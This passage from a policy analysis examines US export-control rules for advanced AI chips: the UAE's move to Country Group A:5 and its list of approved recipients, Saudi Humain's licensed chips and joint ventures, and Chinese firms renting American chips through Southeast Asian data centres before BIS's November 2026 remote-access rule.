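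BIS issued the change as a final rule without first asking for public comments, and classed it as "not significant" for regulatory purposes. In its Federal Register notice, it predicted about 50 fewer licence applications a year and a saving of $950 in paperwork. Neither figure is a good measure of the rule's importance, because one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### What Country Group A:5 changed

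Before July, the UAE was in two of BIS's groups of concern, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology. BIS removed it from both and put it in A:5, with Washington's closest partners in export control. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the move mainly lets exporters use more licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods if the exporter meets set terms. It corrects some press reports that described the move as freeing military goods, satellites and AI hardware from licensing. For example, an American company can now use the exception for temporary exports to take a drone that falls under missile controls to a trade show in Abu Dhabi, but it still needs permission to sell the drone there.

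The broadest of the new exceptions, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), covers military items, some satellites, and equipment for oil production and civil nuclear power. In the UAE, only government agencies and companies that BIS has approved can receive goods under it.

BIS treated AI chips separately because the UAE's promotion would otherwise have opened sales to every buyer in the country. It kept the licence requirement for them and exempted only shipments whose final recipient and end users are all approved. For the most powerful chips, the requirement and exemption were at first based only on BIS's statement of what it would enforce. BIS wrote both into the regulations in November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

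### Who is on the list

| Recipient | What it may receive without an individual licence | Related organisations | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Advanced AI chips; goods under STA | No state-owned companies, contractors or grantees | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Advanced AI chips only | G42 Cloud Technology, by name | 6 April 2027 |
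| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Advanced AI chips; goods under STA | All subsidiaries | None |

The approved list includes the UAE government, so an Emirati ministry or the air force can now buy as many chips as it can afford and run them itself. That goes well beyond what American officials promised in 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres.

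The exclusion of contractors limits this a little. Suppose the ministry at the imaginary 100-megawatt site bought all 50,000 chips. If it hired an American cloud company from the list to run them, the exporter would need no licence. If it hired a local contractor instead, the contractor would probably count as an end user, and the exporter would need a licence.

Khazna, the G42 company that constructs the buildings for Microsoft and Stargate UAE, is not on the list. It can presumably remain the landlord, since its tenants take delivery of the servers, but it would need a licence to own and run chips itself. Some of the companies that discussed joining the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025 are also missing. AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm would need a licence to bring in chips, while Google and Microsoft do not.

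BIS set no limit on quantity. The rule does not include the draft quota of 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, so if that quota still exists, it is in some other agreement.

BIS also did not approve particular sites. It left the address column blank for G42 and Core42 and added a note that companies in that part of the list may take delivery at any of their addresses in the UAE. As worded, the note covers only goods shipped under STA, which neither company can use, so the wording is probably a drafting error. Under the validated end user programme, by contrast, an approved data centre could use chips only at locations that BIS had approved. Chavez worried in 2025 about an operator adding chips and buildings until it had a site no American official had ever assessed, and companies on the list can now routinely expand this way.

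### Three shipments

Imagine that a server maker has three orders from the UAE, each for 10,000 chips.

The first customer is Microsoft, whose Emirati subsidiary will install the servers in a hall that Khazna built. Microsoft is the final recipient and will run the machines, so the exporter needs no licence. However, Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to confirm that the recipient and every end user are approved for the authorisation they are claiming, and to continue their usual checks for sanctions and forbidden uses. If Microsoft later sold the servers to Khazna, it would need a licence, because the sale would be an in-country transfer to a company that is not on the list.

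Core42 has placed the second order. This shipment also needs no licence if it takes place before the company's approval expires. But the approval covers only chips. BIS gave the eight American companies access to the STA licence exception partly so that they could import security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for their data centres. Core42 can't use that exception, so it may need a licence to import such cameras.

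The third order comes from an unlisted Emirati firm. The exporter has to apply for a licence, even if the Emirati state wholly owns the firm. The firm can't avoid this by having Core42 buy the servers and pass them on, because the firm would then be an end user, and BIS requires approval for all end users.

The firm could, however, rent computing time on servers that Core42 kept in its own racks, because it would never receive any hardware. BIS long advised that renting out computing power is a service, not an export, so a tenant is apparently not an end user for this purpose. Any other reading would be impractical, since Microsoft could not serve an Emirati bank until BIS had approved the bank. The list therefore governs who may possess and run the machines, while their customers are subject to other rules and to screening by Core42.

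### Joining the list

To join the list, a company has to ask BIS for an advisory opinion. This is normally a letter explaining how BIS's rules apply to a planned transaction, but here a favourable opinion puts the company on the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS tells the company within another five days.

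Ordinary licence applications involve more departments. Under a 1995 executive order, the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review them, and each has 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that disagrees with the outcome can take the case to a series of interagency committees and finally to the president.

The Defense and Energy departments have no formal role in the new procedure, although they employ many of the government's specialists in weapons and supercomputing. The national security adviser might pass on their views. The Commerce Secretary has to consult other officials but does not need their agreement, and the rule gives them no way to appeal. Each decision also matters more than a licensing decision, because a licence covers a stated quantity and use, whereas a company on the list can keep ordering until BIS removes it.

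For STA, BIS said it would consider national security, foreign policy, and the applicant's ability to follow the rules and record of doing so. It gave no criteria for chips, though presumably it would consider the same factors.

The agencies involved could well disagree. When BIS released the November rule on remote access, it described the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government. Letting one secretary decide settles such disputes faster, but it also gives a sceptical department one less chance to ask who will hold the administrator accounts.

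The list seems to have grown little, if at all. In late October EnterpriseAM still counted eight American companies and two Emirati ones. BIS has since closed the main alternative, the validated end user programme for data centres. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule removed it along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. A company that wants chips in the UAE now needs either a place on the list or individual licences.

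### The promise to MGX

BIS did not add MGX to the list, but said it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment fund that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The sentence is in BIS's explanation of the rule, not in the regulations, so it gives MGX no right to a licence. But other departments can see from it which answer BIS would like. The word "involving" is broad enough to cover a data centre in which MGX is only an investor. Still, BIS can attach security conditions to any licence it grants, so it may have more oversight of MGX's projects than of G42's.

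Critics objected to the favour because MGX's business benefits a company linked to President Trump's family. The company, World Liberty Financial, issues USD1, a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency token that MGX used for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security. According to Just Security, G42's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon, had also paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency business that Trump's family set up with the family of his envoy Steve Witkoff.

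This doesn't prove that the money influenced the rule. The UAE also helped the United States in the war with Iran, which would be reason enough for a reward. But BIS explained its other decisions at some length and gave no specific reason for this one.

### The deadline of 6 April 2027

G42 and Core42 have a temporary approval, and BIS described its end in two slightly different ways. In its explanation, BIS said that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. The regulation itself does not include this condition, and the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

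Read literally, the rule would end G42's approval unless BIS acted, even if G42 moved to Texas. Becoming American would not put G42 on the list of American companies, because BIS approves those by name. If G42 has to apply, it would need to do so by the beginning of March to be sure of an answer in time.

BIS did not define a "U.S. company". Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how seriously to take it. BIS did not answer the outlet's questions. Elsewhere BIS tends to look at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If it used that test here, the result would depend on whom it regarded as G42's ultimate parent. G42 has at least three options, which would have very different effects on who controls its data centres.

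**Incorporation** is the easiest to arrange. G42 could register a holding company in Delaware within days and put its businesses under it. The same people would own it, Sheikh Tahnoon could still chair it, and the same engineers would hold the administrator accounts. American courts would gain more power over the parent company and the data it controls, which would help investigators after a diversion but wouldn't give any American the ability to stop one.

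How much the sale of a majority of the shares would change depends on the buyers. If ten American funds each bought 5.1 per cent, the existing owners would keep 49 per cent and need only one fund's support to win an ordinary vote. A single American cloud company with 51 per cent could replace the board, appoint new managers and take over the control plane. In either case, the Emirati state would keep its police, its power supply and its authority over the land.

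G42 has explored this option. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* cites a September Bloomberg report that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, though no deal was final and G42 declined to comment. Just Security had earlier cited a reported promise by Emirati officials that G42 would become "mostly owned by U.S. investors". Those investors could be funds that never send staff to a data centre.

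The third possibility is **a separately governed unit**. G42 would move its chips, control plane and customer screening into a company with its own American-controlled board, and the rest of the group would stay as it is. The US government already has similar arrangements for foreign-owned defence contractors, in which government-approved American citizens run the business and the foreign owner keeps the profits. This could improve security more than a sale to funds would, with less disruption to G42's ownership. It would work only if the unit employed its own administrators, because its directors could not dismiss administrators supplied by Core42.

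Any of these would be awkward for G42, which sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want to keep their data out of foreign hands. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American control would "fatally compromise" that pitch, because customers would have to worry about American law. A separate unit would limit the damage to the part of G42 that owns the machines, but those customers use the machines.

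June Park of Singapore Management University expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring G42. She thinks the ambiguity will last as long as Washington sees a commercial interest and no evidence of risk. The UAE also has some leverage. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and want it to keep receiving chips, and Emirati funds invest heavily in American AI companies.

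The clause may serve purposes other than security. EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington may want leverage over the UAE's promised $1.4 trillion of investment, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in Intel. If so, Washington may not prefer the form of ownership that best protects the chips.

G42 made no commitment when EnterpriseAM asked, but pointed to its American partners, shareholders and subsidiaries and said it continuously assesses its options. By the start of December there appeared to be no announcement of a sale or a new headquarters. A new Congress takes office three months before the deadline, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's chip policy. BIS could still extend the approval at any time by publishing a notice.

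### Whether the security conditions disappeared

Soon after BIS published the rule, Just Security argued that G42 could now buy chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department had attached to earlier shipments. It also argued that the change removed limits on remote access from China, because those limits were in the licences.

The first claim looks right. BIS made its November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the July rule does not require guards, staff vetting, logs, outside assessors or regular reports. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) makes clear that listed companies need neither a licence nor a licence exception for chips, so they do not have to meet the terms of an exception either.

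In a January 2026 Federal Register rule, BIS set conditions for exporting certain advanced chips to China, including that the recipient must use "rigorous" customer screening to prevent unauthorised remote access. Strangely, BIS did not include this explicit condition when it approved G42.

The licence conditions on chips that had already arrived probably ended too. BIS did not discuss them in the July rule, but an older provision of the export regulations, section 750.7(i), releases exporters and foreign recipients from a licence's conditions once the same goods can go to them without a licence. They remain liable for earlier breaches. On a plain reading, Microsoft and G42 were free of their old licence conditions from 10 July. Microsoft's conditions reportedly included not letting people from D:5 countries train models on its chips. BIS has not published the licences or said how it applies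 the provision here, and some of the same promises may survive in private agreements.

G42 can keep its security measures, including its Regulated Technology Environment, and its contract with Microsoft is still in force as far as anyone knows. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, maintains that the rule will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He may be right, but his company would now be keeping up expensive precautions by choice. In 2024, a G42 executive complained that compliance was driving customers away.

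BIS will also know less about where chips go. Officials learn from a licence application how many chips are going where, and they can require reports afterwards as a condition of the licence. BIS pointed out that exporters using STA must still file records in the American government's export system, but that system doesn't normally cover servers that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who can ask to visit sites, but the officer will find it harder to choose which ones without knowing what has arrived at them.

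### Chinese customers and the rules that remained

Just Security's second claim was too broad in July, and BIS's later actions have made much of it outdated. BIS stated in the rule that approval does not override its controls on particular end uses and end users. Core42 therefore still needs a licence to hand servers to a Chinese company's Emirati subsidiary, under the requirement that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes. The Entity List also remained, and BIS can add a company to it for posing a significant risk of future harm, even if no offence has been proven (Federal Register, 2025).

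These rules were much more effective against Chinese companies that wanted to own servers than against those that wanted to rent them. A company on the Entity List faces restrictions when it is a party to a shipment, and a tenant who logs in from Shenzhen is not obviously a party to one. In November, BIS claimed that a licence had always been required where a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. Few lawyers seem to have read the rule that way beforehand. Even on BIS's reading, a Chinese company could have rented 40 per cent of a large Emirati cluster in August without a licence, unless some other prohibition applied.

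The remote-access rule of November 2026 closed most of that gap. The July approvals do not exempt companies from it, so Core42 now needs a licence to give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The old licence condition reported for Microsoft banned only training, but had no known minimum size. The November rule also covers companies that run finished models, but a Chinese start-up that trains a small model on 100 chips falls below its threshold.

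Part of the checking has moved from BIS to the chip suppliers. According to National Law Review, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether people from China own or control those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the exporter must resolve the problem before it ships. Nvidia or a server maker therefore has to ask G42 some of the questions that a licensing officer used to ask. The supplier has an interest in accepting the answers because it would otherwise lose the sale, though it risks penalties if it ignores a warning sign.

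None of this restores the physical and software security conditions. A site could turn away every Chinese customer and still have careless administrators or a poorly guarded copy of a model. Just Security warns that protecting model weights in the Gulf may become harder because the US government has less information and legal authority there. American cloud companies have strong commercial reasons to protect the weights on their own machines, but a model's owner will have to negotiate its own protections for weights on machines that G42 or a ministry runs.

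BIS cited four reasons for trusting the UAE: its status as a Major Defense Partner, its help in the war with Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its own system of export controls. The export controls are relevant because Emirati customs officers can stop chips from leaving through Dubai's ports, but the officers can't see who has an account on a server in Abu Dhabi. The other reasons suggest that the UAE wants to stay on good terms with Washington, which may deter the state from seizing a site or tolerating a large diversion, but they are little help in judging whether a particular data centre is secure.

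The expiry date gives BIS some leverage over G42 and Core42, and BIS could also remove any recipient from the list by issuing another rule. Until April, the two companies have reason to behave well, but also to order as many chips as they can. If BIS let their approval lapse, it could refuse the next shipment or attach new conditions to it. The chips already installed would stay in place, and the old licence conditions would not automatically apply again.

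## Humain in Saudi Arabia: licensed chips and joint ventures

When BIS licensed advanced AI chips for G42 in November 2025, it approved the same amount for Humain, a Saudi company with similar ambitions. G42 has not needed a licence since July 2026, but Humain still needs one, so the security conditions BIS set in 2025 still apply in Saudi Arabia. They have probably lapsed in the UAE.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Since its launch in May 2025, Humain has built data centres, rented out computing power and developed an Arabic language model, Allam. It aims to have about 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Because the crown prince is also prime minister, a Humain building offers even less protection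 against the state than the landlord's building in the earlier hypothetical.

Humain is preparing to list its shares but has announced no date or size for the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). A prospectus might reveal more about its contracts than its press releases do.

### The November 2025 authorisation

The Commerce Department announced the approvals on 19 November, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explains that the limit applies to computing power, so Humain could presumably use part of it for another maker's chips. A Reuters report carried by the American radio station KFGO valued 35,000 chips at roughly $1 billion.

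The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* covers security in two sentences. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". The word "engaging" suggests that some details were still open when the department announced the approvals. The statement does not name a security standard, an outside assessor or a barred customer, and gives no timetable for reports. The licences may set strict conditions, but BIS does not publish them.

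The two governments also agreed a memorandum of understanding on AI that month. Such memorandums are usually statements of intent that neither side can enforce in court. Reuters' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department said it wanted to formalise the approach it had used with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had both agreed to invest in the United States.

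### What Humain wanted and what arrived

The authorisation covered about 6 per cent of the chips in Humain's announced plan, which was for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. The comparison is slightly unfair because some of those chips were for data centres in the United States, according to Amwal's Arabic report *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. G42 got about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had sought.

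In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment analysts Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk, but they worried about Gulf companies amassing more than about 400,000 H100s, or the equivalent, within two years. At three to five H100s per GB300, Humain's authorisation is equivalent to 105,000 to 175,000 H100s, and its full plan to at least 1.8 million. Leading American data centres have grown since May 2025, so the analysts' thresholds would probably be higher today.

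Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the first Nvidia shipment in December 2025 without saying how many chips it contained. According to Just Security, some Saudi government services were using the new hardware by July 2026. Neither Humain nor G42 appears to have published a total since.

Humain's later plans are smaller or slower. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reported in February 2026 that the company expected to need 400,000 chips over four years. In October, Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia to as much as 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. About 6,000 are B300s, and their installation was due to start before the end of 2026. The other 21,000 are from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, and should follow from mid-2027 if the companies reach final agreements.

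The October order may not fit within the 2025 authorisation. If each B300 counts as one GB300, the order would use up the whole limit at a Vera Rubin chip power of 1.4 times that of a GB300, even without the December shipment. Vera Rubin is a faster generation, so Humain will probably need another licence unless it already has one that BIS has not announced. An American tenant might also get its own licence for part of the order.

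### Who controls each project

Humain has signed agreements with many American companies, and the division of powers differs between them.

| | Humain's own cloud | Amazon's "AI Zone" | xAI data centre | Venture with AMD and Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Humain, apparently | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Operator | Humain | Amazon, possibly with Humain | xAI and Humain "together" | Not published; Humain leads the venture |
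| Who approves customers | Humain, within US rules | Not published; Humain will resell Amazon's services | Not published | Not published; Humain signed the first customer |
| Who can stop the service | Humain | Amazon, if it runs the control plane | Not published | Probably whichever company the venture hires as operator |

**Humain's own cloud** gives the American side the least control. In August 2026 AMD and Cisco announced that a cluster with AMD MI355X chips and Cisco network equipment was serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". AMD (2026) advertises "locally operated infrastructure" for uses including model training. The 6,000 B300s will also go to Humain's cloud customers, including AI companies and government bodies.

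AMD could withhold spare parts, software fixes or the next order, but none of these steps would close a customer's account. A tenant with a hidden Chinese owner using roughly 3 per cent of the B300s would exceed the remote-access rule's licensing threshold, and Humain's own staff would have to discover that owner.

Amazon's AI Zone in Riyadh could hold up to 150,000 chips, some made by Nvidia and some by Amazon. Accounts differ on who will run them. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) says that Amazon and Humain plan to "provide, deploy and manage" the chips. Gulf Construction's *AWS, HUMAIN to set up unique Saudi AI zone* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, will deploy and manage them in a Humain building.

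According to ITWeb, AWS head Matt Garman said that other governments' interest in the Riyadh idea later led the company to create "AI Factories". In an AI Factory, the customer supplies the space and electricity, and AWS installs and manages the infrastructure (AWS, 2025). The site serves only that customer or a "trusted community" that the customer designates. The Riyadh contract may follow the same model, in which case Amazon has administrative control and Humain helps decide who can use the site.

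Humain will also resell AWS services, so Amazon may depend on Humain for information about some customers, much as Microsoft depends on Core42. Amin praised the zone's "groundbreaking commercial model" without explaining it, so it is unclear whether Amazon buys the chips or runs chips that Humain has bought.

Amazon could run the control plane from abroad, but workers in Riyadh have to replace broken parts. In October 2026 a Houthi attack on the city's airport killed at least 13 people. If Amazon responds by keeping fewer employees there, Humain could end up doing more of the hardware maintenance.

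The xAI data centre may reach 500 megawatts, but Elon Musk said the first phase would be 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reports that xAI will deploy about 18,000 GB300s in the first cluster to train future versions of its Grok model. Training them there would put valuable model weights in the kingdom. If the chips counted against Humain's authorisation, they would use just over half of it.

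xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) announces that the partners will "design, build, and operate" data centres together. Joint operation could mean that xAI's engineers hold every administrator account while Humain looks after the cooling. It could also mean that staff of both companies can log in to machines that hold Grok's weights. The agreement is a framework, so the partners may have left this for a later contract. In October 2026 Humain reserved 50 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips for an American client from June 2027. That matches the size of Musk's first phase, but Humain did not name the client.

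Some projects involve even more parties. The Saudi company DataVolt will own and operate a planned campus in Oxagon, on the Red Sea, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Humain is helping to develop it, and the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius has a preliminary deal for up to half of the first 100 megawatts. "Operating" the campus probably means running the building. Nebius would normally run its own servers and rent them to its own customers, who may never deal with Humain or DataVolt.

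### The venture with AMD and Cisco

AMD, Cisco and Humain announced their joint venture in November 2025, with plans for up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030. AMD and Cisco are minority shareholders and will share in the venture's profits and losses, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Reuters that Humain would take the lead and that the partners shared responsibility for the venture's success, by which she seems to have meant commercial success.

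AMD (2025) describes AMD and Cisco as the venture's "exclusive technology partners". Exclusivity guarantees them sales but gives neither company a say over who uses the machines. The announcement omits the size of each stake, the number of directors each company appoints, who will own the chips and who will choose the operator.

The first customer is Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video-generating software. It agreed to take the entire first 100 megawatts, which should make customer screening easier than at a site with hundreds of tenants. But Humain led a $900 million investment in Luma that month, so it had a financial interest in accepting Luma as a customer, even though it was in the best position to refuse. Cisco's sales staff will help sell the remaining capacity, and salespeople usually have a financial incentive to accept customers.

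The partners originally expected the venture to start operating in 2026. By August they planned to begin installing its next phase, of up to 250 megawatts, in 2027. AMD does not attribute the cluster already running in Saudi Arabia to the venture, which may not yet have any machines of its own.

### When a US company is answerable

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that if Washington chose a few Gulf recipients for large shipments, it should consider making those recipients subsidiaries of American companies or joint ventures with them. Officials would worry less about diversion if they knew that a US company was "ultimately on the hook", and they would have more ways to respond. The two analysts accepted that this would not settle which country had final authority over the AI systems on the site.

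A minority stake adds less to that responsibility than it might seem. AMD risks penalties if it ships chips knowing that the buyer will divert them, whether or not it owns part of the buyer. Shareholders are not normally liable for their company's offences. A seat on the board could help AMD learn about a suspicious customer, and would make it harder to claim ignorance afterwards, but AMD would also share the profit from that customer.

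Suppose a Saudi company owns 60 per cent of a joint venture, an American chip maker owns 25 per cent and an American network company owns 15 per cent. These figures are invented, since AMD and Cisco have not published theirs. The Saudi company appoints three of the five directors, and each American company appoints one. The board hires the Saudi company's cloud subsidiary to run the machines, and twelve of the subsidiary's employees hold unrestricted administrator accounts.

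Suppose a start-up in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 chips, and the chip maker's director suspects that a Chinese company secretly owns the start-up. Both American directors vote against the contract and lose three to two. The chip maker can warn BIS and hold back its next delivery, but none of its employees can close the start-up's account. If the operator can approve customers without consulting the board, the American directors might not hear about the start-up at all.

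Now suppose the chip maker owns only 1 per cent of the shares and has no director on the board, but its engineers hold the only unrestricted accounts. The chip maker could still cut off the start-up within minutes. The other owners might sue it for breach of contract, but the start-up would be offline during the lawsuit.

A shareholders' agreement could give the American minority shareholders more control. For example, the board might need their consent to change the operator or accept a large customer, and the operator might have to send them a live copy of the logs. AMD and Cisco may have negotiated all of these rights, or only a share of the profits.

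The Carnegie argument therefore depends on what the American company does at the site. It is strongest for Amazon's zone, where an American company would probably hold the administrator accounts, even though the partners have announced no shared ownership. It is much weaker for the AMD venture, unless the unpublished contracts give AMD or Cisco powers beyond those that come with their shares.

### Chinese equipment and customers

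Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted companies that receive large numbers of chips to remove Chinese technology and cut financial ties with China. They also proposed barring Chinese customers from using the chips remotely to train advanced models. The Commerce Department's statement on Humain and the AMD and Amazon announcements do not mention China or include promises like those G42 made about Huawei equipment and Chinese firms. Humain may have made such promises to BIS as conditions of its licence, but outsiders cannot check their wording or whether Humain has kept them.

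Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and members of Congress have raised concerns about both Gulf countries' links with China, according to EnterpriseAM. A Saudi ministry can therefore be a customer of both Huawei and Humain, and whoever guards Humain's network would need to monitor any connections between the two clouds. Huawei's presence in the kingdom is not evidence that its equipment is in Humain's buildings.

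### Still waiting for the UAE's treatment

Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, said in February 2026 that "the pipes are clear" for American chips to reach Saudi Arabia. But June Park of Singapore Management University told EnterpriseAM that Washington can revoke a licence for a particular product or user, and that Saudi access "may be ephemeral".

Saudi Arabia has not received the same treatment as the UAE. BIS did not mention Saudi Arabia in its July 2026 rule, and neither the US nor the Saudi government appears to have announced a Saudi request for a similar rule. Just Security expected Saudi Arabia to ask for one, and doubted that the US could keep favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel for long.

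Park points to closer defence ties between Washington and Abu Dhabi, and to the BIS export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against smuggling networks. She found it unclear whether Humain had a comparable arrangement. Timing may also be part of the explanation, though Park advises caution here. BIS published the Emirati rule 14 months after the two governments agreed their framework. Fourteen months after the Saudi memorandum would be January 2027.

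The exemption that Amazon and xAI have for their Emirati sites doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, so BIS can still ask who will hold the administrator accounts in Riyadh before it approves the chip exports. It can also make the answer a condition of the licence.

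## Chinese customers renting American chips in Southeast Asia

Humain needs permission from BIS to import advanced AI chips. Until November 2026, a cloud company in Malaysia or Indonesia generally did not need this permission if neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It could buy the chips and rent them to almost anyone, including Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy them.

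Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand began to appear among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Their economies are too small to explain purchases on that scale. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China, but many stayed in Southeast Asian data centres, where Chinese customers used them remotely.

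### From Nvidia to a Chinese user

The Wall Street Journal traced how INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, got its computing power. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Aivres sold 32 racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which rents them to INF Tech. Each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the cluster has 2,304.

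Indosat owns the machines and presumably runs them, but it ordered them only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a client, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, has a much larger arrangement in Malaysia. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 500 Blackwell systems with roughly 36,000 B200 chips. ByteDance planned to use the chips for research outside China and to serve its customers worldwide. Aivres again supplies the servers, according to The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

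Aolani began in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding structure and has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, according to *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* (Tom's Hardware). ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

The new Malaysian hardware would cost over $2.5 billion, while Aolani's existing equipment was worth about $100 million. A company doesn't normally buy equipment worth 25 times what it already has on its own credit, and it is not entirely clear who is paying. If ByteDance provided the money in advance, Aolani would look less like a cloud provider with a large customer and more like an agent buying on ByteDance's behalf. It is also unclear who holds the administrator accounts. Customers of this size often rent whole servers and run their own management software on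 them, which would leave Aolani's staff with little to do beyond maintenance.

Some Chinese companies bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia instead of renting them, so the owner, operator and user all belonged to the same group. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* gives an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips, but this comes from one unnamed source who spoke to the South China Morning Post.

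No company in the two rental chains appears to have broken the law as BIS was enforcing it at the time. Chip exports to Indonesia and Malaysia did not need a licence, the tenants never took delivery of a chip, and Nvidia said that the ByteDance deal complied with US export controls. However, the sale to Aolani would have needed a licence if its ultimate parent were in China, and having a Cayman holding company is little evidence either way.

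BIS later claimed that its 2023 rule had always covered a data centre's main remote user. If that is right, that answer would change, because INF Tech and ByteDance both look like main users. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and by early December neither cloud company appeared to have been publicly charged.

### Why renting a chip is not exporting it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of BIS's powers, covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which all involve an item moving or changing hands. This is enough for most controlled goods, because nobody can use a machine tool or a missile part without having it. But someone can use a computer from thousands of kilometres away by sending it data and receiving the results.

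BIS has been working out how its rules apply to online services since 2009, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). It regarded renting out computing capacity as a service, so a provider would need permission to let a customer download controlled software, but not to let the customer run their own software on the provider's chips.

A trained model can be worth more than the hardware used to train it. A tenant that trains a model in Malaysia can copy the weights to Shanghai and still have them after its account is closed. BIS's only control written for model weights ended with the Diffusion Rule.

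The May 2025 guidance left this distinction in place and added only the warning about knowingly helping to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It did not stop Chinese companies from training ordinary commercial models. A general-purpose model can have both commercial and military uses, but the warning would have applied to Indosat only if it knew of a military purpose, which a tenant would be unlikely to disclose.

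In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS reaffirmed that chip sales to companies with Chinese parents require a licence, wherever those companies are located. The guidance did little about chips that Chinese subsidiaries had already bought, because genuine data centre operators could keep using theirs "until further notice".

For the next five and a half months, the law required ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary to get a licence to buy even 100 advanced chips, but apparently allowed ByteDance to rent 36,000 of them from an unrelated company nearby.

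### What BIS changed in November 2026

The remote-access rule controls chip rentals to Chinese customers through a licence requirement that BIS attached to the chips, rather than simply forbidding the rentals. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer later, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though no server moves. This let BIS regulate rentals using powers that Congress had given it over goods.

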